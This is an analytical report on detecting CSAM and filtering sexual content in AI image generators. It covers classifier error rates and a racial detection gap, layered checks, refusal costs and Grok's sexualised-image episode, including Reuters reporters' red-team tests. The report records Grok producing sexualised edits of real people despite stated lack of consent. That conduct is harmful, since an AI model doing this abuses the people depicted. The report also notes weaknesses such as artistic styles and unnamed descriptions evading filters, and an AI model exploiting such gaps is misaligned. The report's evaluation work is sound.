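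SafetyKit's 90% is a detection rate, so it doesn't measure false alarms. A classifier could reach 90% on drawings by flagging almost every cartoon of a young-looking character. The result is still encouraging, because one would expect a classifier built from past abuse cases to struggle with drawings. Combining it with fal's 72% to describe a tool as "90% sensitive and 72% precise" would be a mistake, because the two companies tested different material and probably used different thresholds.

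### The gap by race

In the card, Rodriguez and colleagues report that, at the main CSAM signal, the classifier detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. It therefore missed about 39% of Black-tagged images, roughly two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that if the test set reflects real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They credit OpenAI for making the gap visible and say it should investigate the causes and show improvement. They also think other classifiers probably have similar gaps, because researchers have found demographic disparities in text moderation and image filtering for years. That is a reasonable expectation, but the size of the gap in other products is unknown.

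The tags are imprecise. OpenAI reports results by *estimated* age, race and sex, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. Two children with the same skin tone may get different tags, and a single category covers people who look very different. A breakdown by skin tone might show a larger or smaller gap.

The test images came from past cases, so the groups may also differ in other ways. Perhaps the Black-tagged images were more often dark, blurred or otherwise hard to classify. As a rough calculation, suppose the classifier detected 90% of easy images and 50% of hard ones, regardless of race. About 72% of a group's images would have to be hard to give a detection rate of 61%, compared with 10% to give a rate of 86%. Such a large difference in the share of hard images is possible, but it would need explaining, and it seems unlikely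 to account for the whole gap.

A likely cause is that the training data contained few images of Black children, which would have given the classifier less to learn from. OpenAI depends on other organisations for this material and can't collect more itself, so Rodriguez and colleagues call the result a challenge for the whole field. They expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently.

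A developer who uses the classifier can't do much about the gap alone. Lowering the threshold for every image would probably catch more of the missed ones, but it would also produce more false alarms. Setting a separate threshold for each race would require a second model to guess people's race from photographs, which would introduce its own errors and raise obvious objections. Adding a detector trained on different data may help, but only if it doesn't miss the same children, and nobody has published the figures needed to check.

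### What is known about Thorn's and Google's classifiers

Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API dominate the small market for outside classifiers that detect novel CSAM. François and colleagues say the two products make up the overwhelming majority of such classifiers that platforms mention in regulatory filings, testimony and transparency reports.

Thorn's classifier takes both images and videos. It is also available through Hive, a company that sells content moderation software. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the software converts each image or video into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, then permanently deletes the original. The classifier works only from the embedding, so Hive doesn't store any CSAM.

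The classifier returns three scores, for CSAM, pornography and everything else, which always add up to 1. Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference* gives an example in which an abusive file scores 0.98 for CSAM and 0.01 for each of the others. The separate pornography score helps show when the classification is uncertain between an adult and a minor. An explicit picture of someone whose age is unclear might score 0.45 for CSAM and 0.50 for pornography. A developer who uses only the highest score would treat it as lawful, but one who sends every file scoring above 0.3 for CSAM to a reviewer would catch it.

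A score of 0.98 doesn't mean that 98% of the images with that score on a particular service are abusive. Thorn, a nonprofit, stresses in *Introducing Safer Predict* that it builds its image and video models on validated data. Validated data matters a great deal for a classifier like this, but it doesn't show how often the classifier is wrong.

Google's tool also handles images and videos. According to OpenAI's developer guide, it gives each item a review priority, which is higher when the item is more likely to contain CSAM. This suits a team that can't check everything, because reviewers can start with the highest-priority items.

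| | OpenAI | Thorn | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Not tested | Yes | Yes |
| Main result | CSAM signal, plus one for AI-generated material | Scores for CSAM, pornography and other, in Hive's version | Review priority |
| Published error rates by threshold | Yes | No comparable figures | No comparable figures |
| Published detection rates by race | Yes | No comparable figures | No comparable figures |

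It's impossible to say which of the three is best. OpenAI's 61.3% looks bad partly because there are no comparable figures for the other two. A buyer who chose one of them because of that figure wouldn't know how weak it was.

OpenAI's general moderation model is a poor substitute for any of them. It is free and accepts images, but its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. OpenAI's *Moderation* states that the model gives unsupported categories a score of 0 when it receives only an image. A developer who didn't know this could easily mistake the 0 for evidence that the image contains no such content.

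### Should makers publish their error rates?

Model cards have been common elsewhere in machine learning since researchers proposed them in 2019. François and colleagues attribute this partly to competition, because developers choosing among hundreds of similar models prefer ones with good documentation. CSAM detection has few sellers and high switching costs, so competition did not force sellers to publish documentation. François and colleagues say the lack of information has also halted some child safety programmes in the EU.

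Offenders could exploit published weaknesses, but François and colleagues argue that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that security specialists advise against relying solely on secrecy. They recommend several layers of protection, so that getting past one isn't enough. This is a good argument for publishing something, but it doesn't settle how much detail to include. A detection rate for a broad group of images helps a safety team a lot and an offender very little. A catalogue of specific images that the classifier misses would help an offender more.

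Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that companies also have to worry about bad publicity and legal liability. The first company to publish is especially exposed, because readers can see its flaws but not its competitors'. ROOST tries to shift some of that pressure onto companies that don't publish through Coop, which displays a model card for every outside tool it connects to and leaves the fields empty if the maker has provided nothing.

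The people making this case aren't entirely neutral about OpenAI's release. François, who co-wrote both articles, is the founding president of ROOST, which OpenAI enlisted to help share access to the classifier. But they called for such cards seven months before the launch, and they didn't play down the racial gap when they praised the card.

Even when a maker publishes a card for its classifier, the results come from its own test on images it selected. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF keep a secure test set of verified material. The body would run developers' models on the set and send back error rates by type of content and demographic group, without the developers handling the images. Every classifier could then be tested on the same set. The body would have to refresh the images and limit repeat attempts, or developers might gradually tune their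 models to the test. OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarking in its card, and ROOST has started research under Rebecca Portnoff, who co-wrote Thorn's 2025 review of company practices, on the accuracy of these tools.

### Choosing a threshold for a given team

Even a very good card can't tell a developer what precision to expect, because the developer's base rate will differ from the test set's. The developer can make an estimate, though. If the card gives a detection rate *d* and a precision *P* at some threshold, and a share *t* of the test images were abusive, the false positive rate is

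*f* = *d* × *t* × (1 − *P*) / (*P* × (1 − *t*))

Suppose a hypothetical classifier has a detection rate of 85% and a precision of 95% on a test set where 30% of the images are abusive. Its false positive rate is about 1.9%. On a service where one image in 10,000 is abusive, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of about 0.4%. This calculation assumes that the service's images are about as hard to classify as the test images, which may well not be true.

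The next step is to compare the expected number of flags with the number that reviewers can handle. For *N* images a day and a base rate *b*,

flags per day = *N* × (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Take a service with 200,000 images a day, 10 of them abusive, and two reviewers who can each check 250 images a day. Again with made-up error rates, its options might look like this:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Flags per day | Abuse images missed per day |
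|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 2% | about 4,010 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 85% | 0.2% | about 410 | 1.5 |
| High | 65% | 0.02% | about 50 | 3.5 |

The team can check 500 images a day, so it should choose the middle threshold. At the low threshold, it would need 16 or 17 reviewers, or its backlog would grow by about 3,500 images a day. At the high threshold, reviewers would have little to do, and the service would miss two more abuse images a day than at the middle one. In general, a team should use the lowest threshold it can keep up with while leaving some room for busy days.

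An image generator can add a second, lower threshold for blocking. It could automatically withhold every picture above it and send only those above the middle threshold to human reviewers. Users would lose about 4,000 harmless pictures a day, 2% of the total, but most could just try again. This wouldn't be acceptable for a service that stores family photographs, where a wrong block might cut users off from their own pictures.

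The developer usually won't know the base rate in advance, but can run a short trial, counting the flags at each threshold to measure the workload and using reviewers' decisions to measure precision. Misses are harder to measure. In the example, the pictures between the low and middle thresholds include about 3,600 harmless ones and one abusive one each day. A reviewer who checked 50 of these pictures at random every day would find an abusive one about once every ten weeks.

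The threshold also needs revisiting when the maker updates the classifier. OpenAI warns users of its general moderation model that rules based on particular scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. A threshold that produced 400 flags a day in one version could produce 4,000 in the next, or 40. A sudden drop is more worrying than a sudden rise because nobody is likely to complain about it.

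## Filtering sexual content at the output

A developer can avoid most judgements about age by blocking all sexual output, which requires a filter that checks each image for sexual content before the user sees it. The filter needs a definition of "sexual", and any definition will sometimes include a museum nude or an anatomy diagram.

### How a filter scores a picture

Many of these filters rely on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 for matching images with captions. CLIP turns pictures and text into embeddings, so that a picture of a dog gets an embedding close to that of the word "dog".

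A developer can build a filter on CLIP in two ways. The first is to compare a picture's embedding with those of chosen words and flag the picture if any of them is too close. Stable Diffusion's own filter does this with 20 concepts, including "nude" and "porn", according to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of image safety filters. The second is to train a small classifier on the embeddings of labelled pictures to recognise explicit images. NSFW Detector, which LAION used on its datasets, works this way. NudeNet doesn't use CLIP. Its makers trained it from scratch on the collection of explicit pictures in which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found abuse images.

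A newer approach is to give the image to a general model that can process both images and text, and ask whether the image breaks the rules. When Qu and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4V, checking 1,000 images took about 50 minutes and cost about $20. At that price, checking the 4 billion images people now make with OpenAI's tools each week would cost $80 million. OpenAI now runs a model of this general kind on every image its generator makes, so the cost has presumably fallen a long way.

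### Why a second filter adds less than expected

The output filter is usually the last of several checks. In the image generator OpenAI launched in March 2025, the chat model could refuse a request and classifiers could block it before any image was generated, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025).

If two filters each miss 10% of prohibited images and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of prohibited images get past both. If the second filter misses half of the images that the first one missed, 5% get through. If both filters miss the same images, 10% get through, and the second filter adds only false alarms.

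OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, has enough detail to measure this overlap. OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to produce prohibited images of all kinds, including sexual and violent ones. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which pictures broke its rules. It then worked out which of those pictures the request check and the image check would each have caught. It repeated the test in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request before drawing. The row of expected rates is calculated from OpenAI's figures:

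| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures drawn | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Expected if misses were unrelated | 97.1% | 88.0% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the request check caught 77.2% of the prohibited pictures on its own, but adding it to the image check raised the share caught by only 8.8 percentage points. This is mostly because the image check had missed only 12.7% of the pictures. The rest of the gap comes from overlap in what the two checks missed. If their misses had been unrelated, about 20 pictures would have got past both, but 27 did. In thinking mode, 58 pictures got past both, close to the 56 expected from unrelated misses.

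The two checks missed some of the same images, but fewer than one might fear. This is probably because one check is applied to the text of the request and the other to the image. Two image filters trained on the same photographs would probably have many more misses in common.

A filter's detection rate is a poor guide to how safe the whole service is. In this table, thinking mode's checks missed 12.5% of prohibited pictures, a larger share than in standard mode. But 0.8% of all its pictures were both prohibited and undetected, compared with 0.9% in standard mode. OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn a prohibited request into a permitted picture, so it drew far fewer prohibited ones. Those that remained may also have been harder to recognise, which would explain the lower detection rates.

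These figures also depend on the grading model. If it misses the same kinds of prohibited pictures as the image check, it will have counted some of them as safe, and the true detection rates will be lower than those reported.

### Filters that learned from photographs

A filter that does well on photographs can do noticeably worse on generated pictures. Qu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with about 10,000 images from LAION-5B and Lexica, an online gallery of AI-generated pictures. Three of the researchers labelled the images as safe or unsafe in 11 categories, including sexual content. The set contained no CSAM.

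They scored each filter with F1, which combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A perfect filter scores 1. These are some of the results for sexual content:

| Filter | Trained on | F1, real images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | Real images | 0.783 | 0.678 |
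| NudeNet | Real images | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded, a research classifier | AI-generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | Not stated | 0.866 | 0.827 |

The two filters known to have been trained on real images did worse on generated ones, while the filter trained on generated images did better on them. This supports the researchers' explanation that filters work less well on images unlike their training data. The researchers don't say what Stable Diffusion's filter was trained on, but it uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained before realistic image generators were common, so the same explanation probably applies.

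The filters often missed nudity in an artistic style, as well as composites of several small pictures. In a small follow-up with 17 photographs and 153 altered versions, three filters generally became less accurate as a photograph looked more like a painting.

An F1 score doesn't show which kind of error a filter makes more often. A score of about 0.727 could come from 60% precision and 92% detection, or from 92% precision and 60% detection. The first filter would block many harmless pictures, while the second would miss four in ten explicit ones.

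The labels were also debatable. Agreement among the labellers was only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Qu and colleagues judged pictures by their content regardless of style, and acknowledge that whether unsafe content remains unsafe when it is art is an open question. A service that permits artistic nudes would count some of the "misses" as correct.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both generators and filters have changed a lot since 2024. The obvious remedy is to include generated images in a filter's training data. Qu and colleagues did this with an open model that processes images and text, and it outperformed the existing filters on five other image collections.

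### Three filters compared with human labels

Leng, Chu and colleagues (*When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, 2026) tested three filters against human judgement to choose one for labelling tens of thousands of generated images. Two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers then counted how often each filter matched their labels.

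| Filter | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 59.0% |
| Unsafe Diffusion, a research classifier | 73.5% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 89.2% |

The research classifier is the one that appears as MultiHeaded in the UnsafeBench results. The Moderation API runs OpenAI's general moderation model.

This comparison measures how well the filters detect unsafe content in general, which the researchers defined to include violent, disturbing, hateful and political images as well as sexual ones. Stable Diffusion's checker looks mainly for sexual content, so it would pass a picture of a bloody fight, and this would count as an error. The 59.0% therefore does not estimate how often the checker recognises nudity.

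Like accuracy, agreement depends on the mix of images. Leng and colleagues don't report the mix, or how many of each filter's mistakes were misses. The comparison is still good evidence that the Moderation API was the best of the three for their purpose, because its lead of nearly 16 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in the sampling.

It is also one of the few outside measurements of the Moderation API on images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives no accuracy figures for images. For sexual content in text, it gives the model a score of 0.950 out of 1 on a measure that summarises precision and detection across all thresholds.

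Leng and colleagues added NSFW Detector to seven generators, then used the Moderation API to check the pictures that it passed. With one generator and one set of prompts, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 47% to 27%. Many of the prompts were for violent or hateful content, which a nudity filter isn't built to catch, so the 27% doesn't measure how much sexual content got through. The result does illustrate why developers need to match a filter to the content they want to block.

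### What refusals cost

Adding another check usually means refusing more permitted requests. OpenAI measured this for GPT-4o image generation by testing the system filters alone and then together with the chat model's refusals. It reported the share of results that didn't break its rules and the share of permitted requests that the system didn't refuse.

| Test | Safe results, filters only | Safe results, with refusals | Allowed requests served, filters only | Allowed requests served, with refusals |
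|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by human testers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Automatically written attacks | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Prompts resembling real use | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Erotic content, human testers | 97.1% | 97.9% | 91.2% | 88.4% |
| Erotic content, automated | 99.0% | 99.2% | 87.5% | 85.9% |

In the automated test, refusals raised the share of safe results from 96.9% to 97.5%, removing about a fifth of the unsafe results that the filters had let through. They also lowered the share of allowed requests that were served from 89.9% to 83.0%. For every 1,000 requests of each kind, there were 6 fewer unsafe results and 69 more wrongly refused requests.

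Whether this is a good trade depends on what the 6 results are. Almost anyone would accept 69 refused requests to prevent 6 sexual images of children, but few would accept them to prevent 6 mildly suggestive pictures of invented adults. OpenAI's totals combine all its categories, so they don't show which kinds of images were prevented. The trade was less steep for erotic content, where refusals in the human testers' set raised safety by 0.8 percentage points and reduced fulfilment of allowed requests by 2.8 points.

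Refusals are imprecise because the chat model must accept or reject a request before an image exists. A request for a figure study could produce an explicit image or an ordinary drawing, and only checking the output can show which. But refusals can block requests whose intent wouldn't be apparent from the finished image.

Wrongful refusals rose much less in the test that resembled real use than in the attack tests, with only 0.3% more of the allowed requests refused. Most people's requests are far from the boundary of what is allowed, while the attack sets probably contained many that were deliberately close to it. A developer who looked only at the attack tests would overestimate how often the filter blocks ordinary users.

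The same test also had the lowest share of safe results, at about 93%, although ordinary use should be easier to handle than deliberate attacks. OpenAI doesn't explain this. The prompts came from its safety categories, so the other 7% isn't a share of everything people generate.

### What developers reported in 2026

The most detailed recent figures on sexual content come from OpenAI's September system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, though the company has since released version 2.6. OpenAI designed prompts to produce prohibited images and ran the same ones on the two 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, and on the older Images 2.0. It counted a failure when the safeguards would have let the user see a prohibited image.

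| Sexual-content prompts | Safe picture generated | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

OpenAI reports that the differences between the three models aren't statistically significant, although Sunburst's measured failure rate was three quarters lower than that of Images 2.0. The percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, in which case the models showed one, two and four unsafe pictures. If Sunburst failed once in 193 prompts, its true failure rate on such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 3%.

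The table also shows that a service can depend heavily on blocking. Sunburst responded with a safe picture to 87.7% of the prompts for hateful content but only 10.4% of those for sexual content, where the safeguards blocked nearly everything else.

OpenAI's figures aren't comparable even with each other. In its April card, OpenAI reported that 0.9% of Images 2.0's pictures were prohibited and undetected, across all categories, and in its September card it reported an overall failure rate of 1.64% for the same model. The higher figure may not mean that the model became less safe, because OpenAI had also been changing its evaluation and its safeguards.

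Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports tests of FLUX.2, a family of five open-weight generators. An outside company, Cinder, ran about 3,800 prompts, some with uploaded pictures, and human labellers judged the results. To identify potential non-consensual intimate imagery, they considered, among other things, whether the output showed someone undressed and still identifiable. For potential CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity anywhere in the picture and other sexual or suggestive features. An explicit picture of an invented adult would probably pass this test but fail OpenAI's.

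Black Forest Labs says its models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open-weight models, and that further training before release had cut failures by 77 to 98%. But it published the rates only relative to the worst model in the test, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. A tenth of that model's rate would be 5% if it failed on half of the prompts, but 0.2% if it failed on 2%. Black Forest Labs also says, without giving a figure, that standard moderation can nearly eliminate the remaining failures. Its licences for the most capable models require filters, but someone running a model on their own computer can leave them out.

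Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's model cards *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) both list CSAM and sexually explicit content among the things the company aims to prevent, and mention safety filtering and tests by specialist teams. Neither card reports how often a prohibited picture gets through or how often the filters block a permitted one. The Flash-Lite card does compare the model's picture quality with its rivals' on 13 kinds of task, with a margin of error for each score.

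| Developer and model | What the test covered | What counted as a failure | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Images 2.0, April | Two checks, all categories | Prohibited picture that both checks missed | 3.9% of prohibited pictures |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5, September | Whole service, sexual prompts | Prohibited picture shown to the user | 0.52% and 1.04% of prompts |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.2 | The models, before deployment filters | Output that people judged to be potential CSAM or intimate imagery | Less than a tenth of other open models' failures |
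| Google, two Gemini image models | Several kinds of internal test | Not stated | No rate |

These companies can't be fairly ranked by their results because they used different prompts, rules and judges, and tested different parts of their systems. A company can get a lower failure rate by writing easier prompts or by blocking more permitted requests.

A weak generator can also look safe because it can't draw what the prompt describes. Leng and colleagues gave seven generators 50 complicated prompts and found that 80% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were garbled or otherwise damaged. The Moderation API labelled nearly all the damaged pictures safe. A better generator with the same safeguards would have had a higher failure rate.

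A fair ranking would need one outside tester to run the same prompts on every service under the same rules, and to count wrongly refused requests. The closest to this was the testing Black Forest Labs commissioned from Cinder, which covered several developers' models but only open-weight ones.

### Blocked art, medicine and sex education

In 2025, OpenAI reported how often GPT-4o refused acceptable requests, but its 2026 system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't include this measure. This makes the newer failure rates harder to interpret, because a service that blocked every request would have a failure rate of zero.

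Even the 2025 figures don't separate artistic, medical and educational images, and an overall rate can hide a serious problem for a small group of users. In the test that resembled real use, the full system wrongly refused 0.7% of allowed requests. Suppose one allowed request in 100 involved non-sexual nudity, and the system refused half of those. Those refusals would add only 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate, but anyone illustrating a guide to breast examination would find the service close to useless.

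What a filter blocks depends heavily on how it defines sexual content. The Moderation API's sexual category covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" and excludes sex education and wellness, so a diagram of the reproductive system is acceptable under that definition. A simple nudity detector can't make this distinction because it looks for exposed bodies and has no information about the picture's purpose. A model that examines the request and the picture together should do better, although no published figures show how much.

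Most of the public evidence is complaints. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people who work in advertising say the filter blocks ordinary swimwear and lingerie pictures, and one reports that it flagged a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. In *False Positive in Image Safety Filters*, an artist says Google's system kept blocking edits of their own artwork and photographs. The artist's project included family portraits, and the error message gave no reason, so the block may have had nothing to do with nudity. These complaints are believable, but they can't show how often the filters wrongly block pictures, since people whose pictures go through have no reason to post.

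Checks meant to protect children also block some harmless requests. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation, it blocked edits to realistic pictures of children, which it identified with a classifier. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier detected 97% of the realistic children, but one in five of the images it labelled as a child showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline cases as children and warned that it might misclassify young-looking adults, which would have prevented them from editing their own photographs.

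Measuring how often a system refuses allowed requests is much easier than measuring how well it blocks CSAM. Museum nudes, anatomy diagrams and breastfeeding guides are generally lawful to collect, so a university or a medical publisher could put together a few hundred allowed requests of each kind and count how many each service refuses.

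## Protecting real people from sexualised images

Whether a sexual picture of an adult is abusive depends on that person's consent, which an image classifier can't detect. Developers therefore protect real adults mainly by deciding which images their products will make. The most public test of those decisions came in the winter of 2025–26, when users of Grok, the image generator on the social network X, made millions of sexualised images.

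### Likeness without consent

A developer can combine a nudity classifier with face recognition, which turns a face into numbers and compares them with those of a reference photograph. Together, the two models can establish that a picture probably shows a naked person who looks like the one in the reference, but not whether that person consented. Consent also applies only to particular uses. Someone may agree to a nude photograph for a partner but not to its publication, or pose for a swimwear catalogue but object strongly to a sexualised edit of the same picture.

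Face recognition also needs reference pictures to compare a face with. A developer can collect pictures of film stars and politicians, but a nurse or an accountant appears on no list of public figures. Covering everybody would require a database of the whole population's faces, which is arguably a bigger threat to privacy than the images it was meant to prevent.

A generator can often draw a celebrity from the name alone because its training data contained many captioned pictures of that person. Private people have some accidental protection because a generator given an ordinary person's name will usually draw a stranger, so anyone who wants a fake of a neighbour normally has to supply a photograph. On a hosted service, the developer can check both the photograph and the instruction before the generator makes anything, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

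### What each rule costs

Blocking all sexual output is the simplest rule, and it requires no information about identity or consent. But it also blocks legitimate pictures, and no single definition of "sexual" fits every case. A picture of a woman in a bikini is ordinary on a shop's website but can be abusive when somebody makes it from a colleague's work portrait. A filter strict enough to block the colleague's picture also blocks the shop's, and one that detects only nudity allows both.

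A narrower rule is to refuse any edit that undresses or sexualises a person in an uploaded photograph. A check can compare the upload with the instruction and the result. Replacing a woman's coat with a bikini breaks the rule, but making the sky bluer in a beach photograph doesn't, so the rule doesn't require a ban on swimwear. However, it also stops people from making such edits to pictures of themselves, and it inconveniences clothes shops that want to show underwear on a model and surgeons who want to illustrate the likely result of an operation.

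Blocking requests that name public figures helps protect people the generator can draw without a photograph. It doesn't protect private people, and users can get around it by describing a person without naming them. It can also block satire or requests about somebody who shares a famous name. Comparing faces in the output with a list of protected people would catch some of the images that name blocking misses, but as with hash matching, a longer list makes false matches more likely. As a hypothetical example, if a face check wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million and the list held 10,000 people, about 1% of pictures of a person who isn't on the list would match somebody who is.

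A service could instead require proof of consent. It might ask the person in the photograph to record a short live video, compare their face with the upload, and ask them to agree to the specific edit. Only this rule addresses consent directly, but it is also the most intrusive of these rules because the service has to collect identity data from people who may never have wanted an account. The face comparison would sometimes be wrong, and even a correct match couldn't show whether a partner had pressured the person into agreeing.

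For a general-purpose generator, refusing to sexualise uploaded photographs seems to offer the best trade-off. It protects people who aren't on any list, and a user who is wrongly refused loses only one edit. The generator also needs a separate rule for celebrities, because it may be able to depict them without an uploaded photograph. Requiring proof of consent makes more sense for a specialist service that sells sexual images, which would otherwise have to rely on its customers' claims that they have consent.

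### Counting the images on X

Shortly before 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could edit images posted there with one click using Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI. Use of the feature rose sharply on 29 December, and X restricted it to paying users on 9 January.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) covers the 11 days in between. The group, a nonprofit that researches online harm, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's feature produced in that time. It used an AI tool to identify the sexualised ones. To identify those showing children, it used an AI-assisted process, and its researchers then looked at the images to confirm that the person was clearly under 18.

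To scale up, the researchers multiplied each share of the sample by the total number of images, so each sampled image represents about 231. The last row of this table isn't theirs but follows from their counts:

| | Sexualised images, all ages | Sexualised images, apparent children |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the sample of 20,000 | 12,995 | 101 |
| Share of the sample | 65% | 0.5% |
| Estimated total | 3,002,712 | 23,338 |
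| 95% range from sampling chance alone | 2.97 to 3.03 million | about 19,000 to 28,000 |

The estimated totals are far less exact than they look. "About 3 million" is a fair summary of the first one. Sampling error hardly affects it, because 20,000 is a large sample, but the AI tool's mistakes could change it a good deal. The tool had an F1 score of 95%, so the true total could range from about 2.7 million, if all its errors were false alarms, to about 3.3 million, if they were all misses.

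The definition of "sexualised" matters more than either kind of error. The researchers counted photorealistic pictures of a person in a sexual position, angle or situation, pictures of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and pictures showing sexual fluids. Their examples include transparent bikinis, women wearing only tape, and Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini with white fluid on her head. But an ordinary picture of someone in swimwear at a pool would also count.

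The group didn't analyse the prompts or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell which pictures were edits of real people rather than images of invented ones, who had consented, or which originals were already sexualised. Three million is an estimate of sexualised pictures, and the number of victims could be much smaller.

The estimate for children counted only people who were clearly under 18, which probably left out many older teenagers and made the figure too low. But it used the same broad definition, so some of the 23,000 images may show a child in swimwear and not meet a legal definition of CSAM. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. The research supports neither "at least" nor "CSAM", and the researchers had taken steps to avoid viewing CSAM.

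A separate analysis by AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, gives some support to the overall picture. It examined more than 20,000 Grok images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Most of these people were women, and 2% appeared to be minors. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, about 0.8% of the sexualised images appeared to show children. The two groups collected their images differently, and the Center's stricter test of age may explain part of the gap.

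### A product's choices

xAI's rules probably allowed much of what the researchers counted, or very little was enforcing them, so it would be a mistake to treat the 3 million images as 3 million classifier errors. If xAI had meant to block every one of them and its filter had missed one prohibited image in ten, users would have had to request 30 million such images for 3 million to get through. Grok produced 4.6 million images of every kind during the same period. That count leaves out refused requests, so 30 million requests is possible but very hard to believe.

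The figure for children is stronger evidence of failed safeguards, because xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited sexualised images of minors.

Several decisions made misuse easier. X put the editing tool on other people's photographs, so users didn't have to save a picture and upload it elsewhere. Grok's account posted the results publicly. xAI also offered a "Spicy Mode" for sexual images. Vergnolle cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle argues that the missing guardrails were "removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. That motive is Vergnolle's interpretation, but a team of that size could hardly have kept up with a service with tens of millions of monthly users.

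The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk assessment reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

### The January restrictions and a retest

On 14 January 2026, X's safety team announced what Kapoor describes as measures to stop Grok from undressing real people. Grok's public account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users. X would also block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, through either that account or the Grok feature inside X, wherever such pictures are illegal. X kept image creation and editing through the account limited to subscribers, which it presented as a way to hold abusers accountable.

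Gizmodo called the announcement confusing because the rules differed depending on whether a user tagged the Grok account or opened the Grok tab. Blocking by country is also weak because it depends on where the user is, and the person harmed by the image may live in another country where it is illegal. Charging for access makes users easier to trace and probably reduces their number, but it doesn't change what the generator will make.

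Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, tested the new restrictions on the Grok chatbot. They gave it photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, often adding that the person hadn't consented. Reuters published the results on 3 February 2026 in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the details.

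Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. With so few prompts, the drop could easily be due to chance. Because Grok was still producing these images in the second round, the first round's results can't be explained by X still introducing the restrictions.

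In the other 24 cases, Grok called the request inappropriate only seven times. Sometimes it gave no response or a generic error, and sometimes it drew a different person who appeared to be invented. Reuters reported one clear improvement, that Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised images in such large numbers. X and xAI didn't answer detailed questions about the results, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

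The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This is the best evidence that Grok's results reflected its maker's choices. The prompts stated the lack of consent, so no system had to infer it from a picture, and the other companies' systems acted on that information. The test is weaker evidence of how well those systems protect people from a user who lies about consent. Reuters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so its percentages don't apply to such requests.

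The test also illustrates how unreliable users' claims about consent are. The people in the photographs were colleagues taking part in an experiment and had presumably agreed to it, but the prompts said they had not. A generator should still refuse when a user says there is no consent, but it can't rely on a user's claim that someone has consented.

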